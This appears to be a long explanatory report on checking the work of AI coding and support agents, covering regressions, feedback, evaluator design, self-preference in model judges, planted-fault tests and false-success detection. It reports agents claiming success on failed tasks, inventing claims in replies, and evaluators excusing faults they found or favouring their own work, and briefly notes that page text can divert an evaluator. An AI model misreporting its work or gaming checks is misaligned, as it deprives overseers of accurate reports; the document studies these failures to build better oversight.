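Pan and colleagues describe how a mistake can spread in a library that reads lists of changes to files. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, split text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next request needed similar logic, and the agent read its earlier code, reused the faulty method and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' version of the code, it solved the second request.

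Agents rarely repair such faults later without being told. In BOBA-Bench, 12,401 tests failed at some point during a chain, and only 27% ever passed again. The repairs usually came within one or two requests.

### What agents break, and why their own tests miss it

Testing only the new feature would have missed many of the faulty submissions. In 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, the submission passed every test for the new request but broke earlier behaviour. Another 6% failed tests for both the new request and earlier behaviour, so 44% included a regression. The remaining 56% failed only the new request's tests.

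Regression was still the most common single cause of failure, because the failures of new tests were split among several causes, such as missed requirements and wrong logic. A model labeled the causes, so the labels are only indicative, but the pass and fail counts came directly from the tests.

Most of the regressions damaged the agent's own work. Of those that were the first failure in a chain, 85% broke a test for an earlier request in the same chain. One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. For request 8, GPT-5.6 correctly built three markers that a programmer can attach to a function to turn it into a command, including two that also had to work when used alone.

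Request 9 asked for a way to combine the markers. The agent, now in a fresh conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the markers were new and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" ("decorator" is the programmers' term for such a marker). It then rewrote two of the markers so that they no longer worked alone. The new code passed all 41 application tests the agent could see and the hidden test for request 9.

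The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was little evidence that the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Agents tend to write tests that cover what they built rather than what was requested.

In a side experiment, showing the agent the tests for earlier, accepted requests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Some of the gain came from warnings about regressions, and some came from names and conventions in the tests that the next request relied on. The tests for the current request can still be kept hidden. The clinic can hide the cancellation tests while the agent builds cancellation. Once the clinic accepts the feature, it can put a copy of the tests in the project and keep the original where the agent can't access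 it, for use in the final check.

### Telling the agent that something is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta tested how little information an agent needs to repair its work. In the simplest version, whenever a request left a hidden test failing, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models they were too small to distinguish from chance.

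After agents repaired a mistake, the next request failed 3–12% of the time, about as often as after work that was right from the start. The failure rate was 23–31% after an unrepaired mistake. The comparison is only suggestive, because the requests agents repaired may have been easier.

The repairs also caused new failures, and the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each repair started in a fresh conversation, so the agent had to work out what the code did before it could fix it. Because a repair can break other tests, the procedure reruns the whole suite afterward, not only the test that failed.

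Naming the failing tests worked considerably better than the bare message. Under the same conditions, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when it knew which tests had failed, but only 16.8% when it didn't. Four rounds of the bare message raised that to 28.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1% in one round with the failing tests named, and 14.4% after four rounds of the bare message. Agents also broke other tests more often when the failing tests were named (in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5–7%), because they changed more code.

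Repeating the message has limits too. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 received the bare message up to eight times in the same conversation. They eventually repaired 54–59% of their mistakes, but no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. An agent that has failed three or four repairs is probably missing a fact that a person can identify.

Agents coped fairly well with false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, again within a continuing conversation. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half erased most of the gain from checking. False alarms may do more harm when the agent starts a fresh conversation. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, GPT-5.6 broke something in 2% of its needless repairs if the conversation continued and in 7% if a new one began. GPT-6 Astra did not show this difference at that rate.

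All the true alarms in these experiments came from hidden tests that the developers had written. The clinic doesn't have such tests for features that nobody has built before. Its own tests will cover less, so a one-word warning will probably bring it a smaller gain than the rise from 51% to 59% in the experiments. The clinic can try each feature before sending the next request and tell the agent exactly what went wrong. Saying that a patient's appointment stayed in the calendar after cancellation helps the agent in the same way as naming a failing test.

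### Asking a second agent to review finished code

To test whether another agent could replace the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half correct and half faulty. Each faulty implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewer worked in a fresh container, could run the code and write its own tests, and could make up to 60 model calls. It had no access to the hidden tests or to the identity of the model that had written the code. It could accept, reject or abstain.

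The reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models, including all the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the faulty implementations. The three GPT models rejected more of the faulty ones, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68–82% of their own faulty work, compared with 37–52% of other models' faulty work. Writing tests did not help, even though the reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code in at least 94% of reviews. Limiting the analysis to those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points.

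This test was hard because every faulty implementation had already passed its author's own inspection, so the obvious mistakes were gone. But a reviewer in a real project also sees only work that an agent has declared finished.

Opus 5.5, the best of the ten reviewers, caught about 23% of the faulty implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. If 86 of 1,000 requests are faulty, roughly the rate in BOBA-Bench, such a reviewer would catch about 20 of them and wrongly reject about 71 correct ones. Agents tolerated false alarms at about that rate, so the review might still help a little on balance, but nobody has tested this combination. The review can't replace the earlier tests, which would catch every regression they cover.

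### Where the studies agree and where they differ

Three other studies make agents build on their own work. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, on 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them through a series of stages called checkpoints. The specifications described only each program's external behavior, so the agent made every decision about its internal structure. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated a team's working cycle. One agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, a second agent implemented them, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times.

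| Study | Starting point | Length | What the agent learns about failures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | Existing projects | 20 requests | Nothing | 51% of chains pass every test at the end |
| Pan and colleagues | Existing projects | 3 changes | Nothing | At most 24% of sequences stay fully correct throughout |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Empty folder | 3–8 checkpoints | Nothing | Best model passes 14.8% of checkpoints; none completes a whole problem |
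| Chen and colleagues | Existing projects | Up to 20 rounds | Failing tests shape the next requirements | Most of 20 models break something in over three quarters of projects |

The results in the last column measure different things and mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. In Pan and colleagues' study, the best combination of system and model solved only 53% of the first changes, before the agent had any earlier work of its own to build on. Their instructions had a median length of 24 words, compared with 493 in BOBA-Bench, and nearly half restated short commit titles. The shorter instructions may have left more for the agent to guess. The newest model Orlanski and colleagues tested was GPT 5.5, so current models might well score higher.

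Chen and colleagues counted a project as damaged if any test broke, even if the agent fixed the problem in the next round. Only two Claude Opus models completed more than half of the projects without breaking a test. Because failing tests fed into the next round's requirements, this result suggests that feedback after a test breaks does not stop agents from causing regressions, although it gives them a chance to fix the damage.

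The studies agree more closely on how much a check of only the newest feature misses. Pan and colleagues found that having an agent work from its own code lowered its score by 5.6 points when they counted only the new change, but by 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. In *SlopCodeBench*, GPT 5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but passed both the new and earlier tests at 14.8%. Almost half of the checkpoints that passed the new tests therefore failed at least one earlier test.

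Damage from earlier changes also persisted in every study that measured it. In Pan and colleagues' study, two thirds of the later changes started from code that already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those ended with all tests passing. When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This matches the result from BOBA-Bench, which used different projects and mostly different models.

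Whether untidy code matters in itself is less settled. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overloaded functions. For a function f, they define

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with more than ten paths. It rose over the course of 77% of the runs, and agents' code was on average twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source projects. Asking for cleaner code gave a better first version but didn't slow the decline afterwards.

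Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, was clearly associated with failure on the next task once the earlier tests passed. But their sequences had only three steps, and the developers' median change was 17 lines long, whereas agents in *SlopCodeBench* designed whole programs and then had to build on their own designs. BOBA-Bench covers longer sequences, and the gap between agent and human code did not grow steadily even after 14 requests, but this comparison was possible only where the agent had got everything right.

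One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how code can pass every test and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code in the project relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. Rerunning the earlier tests could not have revealed the problem, because none of them covered the missing definitions. A developer who read the agent's original change might have noticed the omission.

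## Setting up a separate evaluator

A developer who read every change and tried every page would catch much of what the tests miss, but the clinic has no developer to spare. A model can do some of that work for a few dollars. The agent that built the cancellation page is a poor judge of it, although asking that agent would be the simplest arrangement. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre, especially in areas like design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

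### Why agents overrate their own work

The conversation is part of the cause. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate how correct each patch was. The models gave some ratings in the conversation where they had written the patch, and others in a new conversation where the same patch appeared in a user's message.

AUROC measures how well the ratings separated good patches from bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings were inflated mostly for faulty patches. Giving the model more room to reason did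 not consistently improve the results.

The 0.99 figure does not predict how well an evaluator will do on a real project. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench also started fresh, and they did little better than guessing on faults the worker had already missed. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and models from 2025, and did not study long runs. The comparison between conversations is more useful because the patch was the same in each.

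An evaluator that uses the same model as the worker may repeat the worker's misunderstanding, even in a new conversation. If the worker took "cancel" to mean hiding the appointment from the patient's list, a second copy of the model may well read the request the same way and approve the page.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can start with a fresh context, follow its own instructions, run on a different model, gather its own evidence, and be barred from editing the work. A builder can choose each of these separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

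The experiment just described supports using a fresh context, which is also inexpensive. Asking a follow-up question in the old conversation saves some money because the system can reuse what it has already processed, but Khullar and colleagues conclude that it probably reduces accuracy. They also found that testing can miss this loss. When a model rated patches that another model had written, the follow-up format looked as good as the fresh one.

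The evidence for giving the evaluator separate instructions comes only from practical experience. Anthropic reports that moving the judging to a second agent did not by itself end the leniency, but that making this agent sceptical was far easier than making the worker critical of its own work. This is probably because the worker's instructions have to push it to finish, while the evaluator can be told to look only for faults. A sceptical evaluator can also raise false alarms, as the GPT reviewers in BOBA-Bench did.

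An evaluator needs to open the page and query the database itself, because reading only the worker's closing report doesn't check the work. Access alone isn't enough, though, as the BOBA-Bench reviewers' work showed even though they could run the code.

The case for denying the evaluator edit rights is based on reasoning. Once an evaluator repairs a fault, it is partly judging its own work in the next round, which biases its judgment. It could also make a check pass by weakening the check. If it fixes faults without reporting them, the clinic loses the record of how often the worker makes mistakes.

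### Do models favour their own work?

The remaining choice is whether the evaluator should be a different model. A model may rate its own work higher than other judges do because it is lenient with everyone or because it prefers its own work. It may also rank its own work first because that work is better. Several recent studies separate these explanations by having different judges rate the same work.

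Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. For each answer they calculated

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

A positive value means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the others did. All eight models showed a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places in a list of eight. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 came fourth, at 0.97, which was close to the highest its bias could have been because the other judges already placed its answers second on average.

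This measure compares judges with one another and has no answer key. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used an answer key in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked models whether programs met yes-or-no criteria taken from the unit tests of a coding benchmark. They then compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs and those of unrelated models on criteria the programs had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake about 1.8 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 about 20 times as often. Several other models showed no clear difference.

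GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in that experiment, with 97% of its verdicts right, so favouritism is probably the wrong word. The bugs GPT-5 leaves in its own code tend to be ones it cannot detect, though it can detect many that other models leave. Whether the cause is favouritism or undetected bugs, the clinic still gets a broken page approved. On simpler criteria, such as "no commas", most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

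Using another model from the same company as the evaluator only partly reduces self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, with no judge seeing its own output. Each family still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, word by word, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the measured effect. This is consistent with judges preferring familiar text, but doesn't prove it.

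*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against self-preference. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without labels. Seven rated their own selections higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. A further analysis of all ten judges also found no significant preference.

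The models selected from ready-made sentences and wrote none of the text themselves. The study therefore rules out, for this task, that models prefer their own choices. It does not rule out that they prefer their own phrasing or overlook their own bugs, and both are risks when a model evaluates websites and code.

What the evaluator is told about authorship matters less. Showing the models' names reduced the bias in Ansari and colleagues' study by only 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own selection" raised ratings by about 0.4 points out of seven compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. Khullar and colleagues concluded that such statements hardly matter, but they saw differences of up to about half a point out of ten, so their results are closer to Chae and colleagues' than that conclusion suggests. Leaving authorship out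 of the prompt has no downside.

An evaluator from a different model family than the agent is worth using if it is about as capable as one from the same family, but the added independence doesn't justify replacing a strong evaluator with a weak one. When Pombal and colleagues combined several judges, using good judges reduced the bias more than using varied ones. Models from different companies also share some errors, so several evaluators can vote for the same wrong answer.

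### Anthropic's experiment with three agents

*Harness design for long-running application development*, a post Anthropic published in March 2026, describes the best-documented evaluator for long runs. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked in one sentence to build a "2D retro game maker" with level and character editors and a mode for playing the result. It attempted the task once as a single agent and once in a three-agent harness.

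The planner turned the sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten stages of work called sprints. The planner described what to build but mostly left out how, because an early technical mistake would have carried into all the later work. The worker, which Anthropic calls the generator, built one feature at a time and checked its own work before handing it to the evaluator for testing.

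Before writing any code for a sprint, the worker proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on a sprint contract. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic add that the evaluator objected to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The agents communicated only through files, so a person could follow the negotiation afterwards.

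The evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser. It clicked through the pages as a user would, and also tested the server's interface and the state of the database. It graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint that fell below the threshold for any of the four went back to the worker with a detailed account of what was wrong. As with the strict score for rubrics, good design could not make up for a broken feature.

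The post gives three of the evaluator's findings:

| Criterion in the contract | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles | The tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended |
| The user can delete a character's starting point | The delete key required two settings, and clicking on the character set only one |
| A program can reorder the frames of an animation | The server took the word "reorder" for a frame number and returned an error |

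According to Prabaker and Wilson, the fault in the last row had passed the unit tests.

The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and its game did not respond to the keyboard. The harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable. That game still had faults that the evaluator had missed. The player's character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, a wall in one level was too high to pass, and users got no instructions to create characters before trying to place them. Bugs also remained in deeply nested features that the evaluator had barely tried.

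The comparison used one run of each arrangement, and the person who designed the harness also judged the results. The harness also had a far longer specification to meet and 18 times as long to work, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The specific faults in the table are better evidence that the evaluator was useful, but nobody counted the faults it missed, so the share it found is unknown.

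### Tuning the evaluator, and using it less often

The evaluator was poor at first. Anthropic's author watched it identify real problems, rationalize them as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and rarely tried edge cases. Prabaker and Wilson describe early versions that found bugs but deferred them instead of requiring fixes.

The author improved the evaluator over several rounds by reading its logs, looking for judgments he or she disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions to correct them. For visual design, worked examples with detailed scores also kept the grading from drifting between rounds. The clinic could do the same with ten finished features. The receptionist would try each one and note what is wrong, and someone would compare the notes with the evaluator's log. If the evaluator never tried cancelling twice, the instructions need a line about repeated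 actions. If it saw the fault and excused it, the instructions need a rule that a failed criterion is a failure, however small it looks. The evaluator will look good on the ten features used to tune it, so a fair measurement needs different ones.

Criteria also influence the worker that reads them. In an earlier experiment on web design, the phrase "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. That experiment ran for 5 to 15 rounds of criticism and revision, and the author often preferred a middle version to the last.

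When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which still mattered. The new model could build coherently for over two hours without sprints, so Anthropic dropped them, along with the check after each one. The evaluator now examined the whole application at the end of a build. Anthropic kept the planner because the worker built less without it.

The author tested this version on an audio workstation, a program for composing and mixing music in a browser. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70, over three rounds of building and checking. In the first round, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator could set a tempo and add a melody, but Claude cannot hear, and the people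 who listened found the music poor.

The three checks cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The second and third builds, which addressed the evaluator's findings, cost another $42.77. Together they made up about 43% of the total, so a budget for an evaluator needs to cover repairs as well as checks.

Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone. That is sensible, but leaving all checking to the end is risky, because current models in BOBA-Bench failed much more often when they built on an undetected mistake. The clinic can run its tests after every feature, which costs almost nothing, and use the evaluator at the end of a build and for features where a mistake would be serious, such as anything that changes appointments.

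### Evaluators that gather their own evidence

Researchers call an evaluator of this kind an Agent-as-a-Judge, after a design first published in 2024. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, contrast it with a judge that reads only what it receives. They write the ordinary judge as

verdict = J(x, C),

where x is the work and C is everything supplied with it, such as the criteria and some examples. If the state of the database is in neither x nor C, a verdict on whether the appointment is gone is a guess.

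An Agent-as-a-Judge works in steps. At step t, it chooses an action aₜ based on its findings so far, sₜ, then adds the resulting observation oₜ to form sₜ₊₁. After the last step T, it gives a verdict based on s_T. At the clinic, the judge might first cancel an appointment in the browser and see a confirmation page, then query the database and find the appointment still listed. The verdict is then "not met". Asking the same judge five times and taking a vote doesn't count as Agent-as-a-Judge, because the votes don't add new evidence or examine earlier findings.

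Evaluators differ in how they choose their next check. Some follow fixed rules, such as querying the database after every cancellation. Others look further only when the evidence seems weak, or choose each check based on what they have just observed. The most active ones create new situations, for example by cancelling the same appointment in two browser windows at once. Fixed rules are easier to audit and repeat, while free exploration can find faults that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's evaluator combined the two, working through the contract's criteria but choosing its own route through the application.

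The measured gains from giving a judge tools or extra checking steps are uneven. You et al. compared five such judges with three that only reason, all built on small models. On RM-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, one of the five scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best reasoning-only judge. The other four scored between 50% and 67%, below all three reasoning-only judges. On JudgeBench, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best reasoning-only judge scored 67.7%.

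These benchmarks consist of finished pairs of texts, with no website to open or database to query, so they barely test an evaluator's ability to find evidence. The results undermine the assumption that tools and extra steps automatically improve a judge, but they provide little information about whether opening the clinic's website helps. You et al. call for benchmarks that would test this.

An evaluator that gathers evidence can also fail in new ways. It may check the wrong claim, misread a tool's output, or carry an early mistake through to the verdict, which then looks well supported because it comes with a long log. Text on a page can contain instructions that divert the evaluator, and its own tests can change data. The memory component of the 2024 design brought little benefit and may have spread errors between steps.

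### Choosing what the evaluator reads, runs and returns

The following procedure puts these findings together for the clinic. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Give every criterion that a program can check to a program. The evaluator gets the rest, along with some time to explore freely.
2. Let the evaluator read the original request, the agreed criteria and the list of changed files. Withhold the worker's conversation, its closing report and its name. For a criterion about procedure, supply the tool calls and their results without the worker's comments.
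3. Start the evaluator in a fresh context, on a different model family if an equally capable one is available.
4. Give it a clean copy of the website with invented patients, a browser, and permission to query the database. It may write tests in its own folder. It may not change the code, the official tests or the criteria, and it has no access to real appointments.
5. For each criterion, have it use the feature as intended, try to break it, and inspect the state left behind. After a cancellation, this means looking at the database and the calendar as well as the confirmation page.
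6. Require one record per criterion, with a verdict of "met", "not met" or "could not check". The record should let someone else repeat the test:

```json
{
  "criterion": "A patient cancels a future appointment online",
  "verdict": "not met",
  "steps": "Logged in as test patient 4, opened Thursday's appointment, clicked Cancel",
  "expected": "Database lists it as cancelled; calendar offers the slot",
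  "observed": "Confirmation page appeared; database unchanged",
  "evidence": ["screenshot-07.png", "query-03.txt"]
}
```

7. Let a program decide from these records whether the work passes. The evaluator then has no opportunity to report a fault and approve the work anyway, as Anthropic's did. "Could not check" goes to a person, and only the clinic can waive a criterion.
8. Return the failed records to the worker, rerun all the tests after each repair, and have a new evaluator session check the result. Save every version, since the last may not be the best, and call a person after about three rounds.
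9. Once the verdicts are final, compare them with the worker's closing report. Each feature that the worker reported as finished and the evaluator found broken is a suspected false success, and a person can confirm it by repeating the recorded steps.

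## Testing whether the evaluator can tell good work from bad

The clinic's evaluator now returns a verdict on each criterion, but nobody knows how often those verdicts are wrong. To find out, someone has to give it work already known to be good or bad and count the faults it misses and the false alarms it raises. The test needs both kinds of work because an evaluator that approves everything looks accurate when all the work is good, and one that rejects everything catches every fault.

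### How to run the test

1. Collect finished runs and label them. Someone who knows the clinic tries each feature, looks in the database, and records whether the work meets the criteria before seeing the evaluator's verdict. A second person labels a sample independently, because errors in the labels limit what the test can show.
2. Plant faults in correct runs. Copy a correct run, change one thing, and replay everything after the change so that the logs and the database agree with it.
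3. For each planted fault, note whether it alters anything the evaluator will receive.
4. Run the evaluator on good and bad runs in random order, with the same model, instructions and tools as in real use.
5. Count misses and false alarms, separately for each type of fault.
6. Read the reasons behind a sample of verdicts. An evaluator can reject a faulty page because of a problem that isn't there.
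7. Repeat the test, on cases not used for tuning, when the evaluator's model, instructions or tools change, or the software that runs the model.

Planting faults helps because real failures are scarce at first, and nobody can be sure they have found them all. For the cancellation page, the clinic could make one copy that shows the confirmation but leaves the database unchanged, and another that never returns the slot to the calendar. In a third, the page could work, but the trajectory would lack the test run that the agent's closing report mentions.

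*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a record of tool calls, such as a wrong argument, a missing step, or an altered tool result. One of them pads the run with repeated steps to catch evaluators that prefer longer work. The paper gives no results for these nine, but it does for damaged written answers. A small model preferred the undamaged answer 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili, with only ten original answers per language. If the clinic's patients write in two languages, the test should cover both.

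### Planted faults in 400 support-desk runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, and confirm that the customer is eligible. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and its reply may claim only what the tool results support. Like a real payment tool, the simulated one pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility.

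A script that follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. A program then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the rest. Every faulty run therefore has a correct original, and the labels need no human judgment.

Mohammadi used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, as two different evaluators. The reply-only evaluator received the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step-checking evaluator received every tool call and result, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

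Four of the six fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged. For example, if the agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, the customer gets the same message as in the correct run. The reply-only evaluator cannot detect such a fault, yet its recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) was between 34% and 76% on these four types.

It got these scores by flagging many runs regardless of the fault. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, including 13 of the 17 full-price refunds but none of the 50 runs in which the agent escalated because the item was too old or non-refundable, or the order belonged to someone else. The two fault types with recall above 70% are the two that occur only in runs that pay a refund, which this evaluator tended to flag anyway.

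Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with its own original:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A value of 1 means the evaluator flags every faulty run and none of the originals. A value of 0 means it flags the originals as often as the faulty runs, so its recall is no evidence that it detects the fault.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step-checking: recall |
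|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

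The step-checking evaluator flagged none of the 100 correct runs, so its paired discrimination equals its recall. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the same instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

The larger model checked the agent's steps but usually missed invented claims in the reply. In one faulty run, the reply ended by claiming that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The model judged all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It flagged all eight runs that promised the customer a voucher, but only one of the 42 with one of the other three invented sentences. The clinic's evaluator should therefore have a separate instruction to compare each statement in the agent's report with the evidence, though Mohammadi did not test whether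 this works.

Taking a majority vote over three verdicts from the step-checking evaluator tripled the running time without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the evaluator hadn't flagged the run in any of its three verdicts.

### Separating the evidence from the instructions

The step-checking evaluator had both more evidence and stricter instructions than the reply-only one. To separate the effects of evidence and instructions, Mohammadi ran all four combinations. The table gives the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

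| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the evaluator to check steps it could not see did not help. Once it could see them, it caught all 100 improper refunds, even when told to judge only the reply. The instruction to check steps mattered for faults that did not affect the refund. Without it, the evaluator caught 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

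These runs also showed why an evaluator should be tested again when the underlying software changes. Between August and October, Mohammadi updated the program that runs the model but kept the same model and prompts. The reply-only evaluator changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, and its recall on the four undetectable fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The step-checking evaluator changed only eight verdicts.

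### Planted faults are not always like real ones

The zeros for the reply-only evaluator would hold for any model, because those faults don't change the evaluator's input. The other figures come from two small 2024 models and one simulated support desk, so they are a poor guide to how often a current evaluator would err.

Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi ran the Qwen model as the agent 60 times, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking evaluator flagged only 6 of the 13, although it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the planted stops, the agent always replied that it was looking into the matter, whereas in the seven real ones the evaluator missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a resolution.

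The reply-only evaluator flagged 11 of these 13 runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the checker could not detect two of the six fault types. Still, the clinic should add all the real failures it finds to its test set and model new planted faults on them.

### Why evaluators believe confident endings

Advani studied failures by real agents in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. The benchmark's final-state checks marked 1,730 of the conversations as failed. Advani classed 616 of these as false successes by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed". A human check of 200 such classifications confirmed 91.5% of them.

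False successes made up 36% of the failures, or about 6% of all runs. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked rather than checks of whether it had. It was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such a check may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks contained only 15 false successes and also differ from the others in other ways.

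A second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps such as email and payments. Some of these agents record a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 76%. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Advani then tested whether five models could tell false successes from true ones in the τ²-bench conversations. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Across 25 combinations of model and prompt, the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving it the full task specification, including a list of the expected actions, produced 0.63.

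To find out what misled the evaluators, Advani compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it could not complete the task. Both groups had failed, so an evaluator that relied on the evidence should have scored them about the same. Instead, three evaluators rated the false successes, which ended confidently, as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But removing the closing message improved the AUROC of four of the five evaluators by less than 0.08 each and slightly lowered that of the fifth. Trust in the closing message can therefore explain only part of the poor results.

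### Simple classifiers as an alternative

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs and learn from labelled runs which ones accompany false successes. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 and took about a millisecond per verdict. In AppWorld, classifiers that used only the sequence of calls distinguished false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The best language model, which also saw only the names of the calls and not what they returned, scored 0.54.

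The classifiers learned the vocabulary of their own domain. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The mix of domains probably inflated the classifiers' scores in the main comparison. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. On that mix, a program that only recognised telecom conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Advani tried to balance the domains in the evaluators' test set, so the evaluators probably benefited less from this shortcut.

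A second comparison in the study is more misleading. When each method flagged 10% of the runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best evaluator caught 13%. But the share of false successes in a test set must equal

share flagged × precision / recall,

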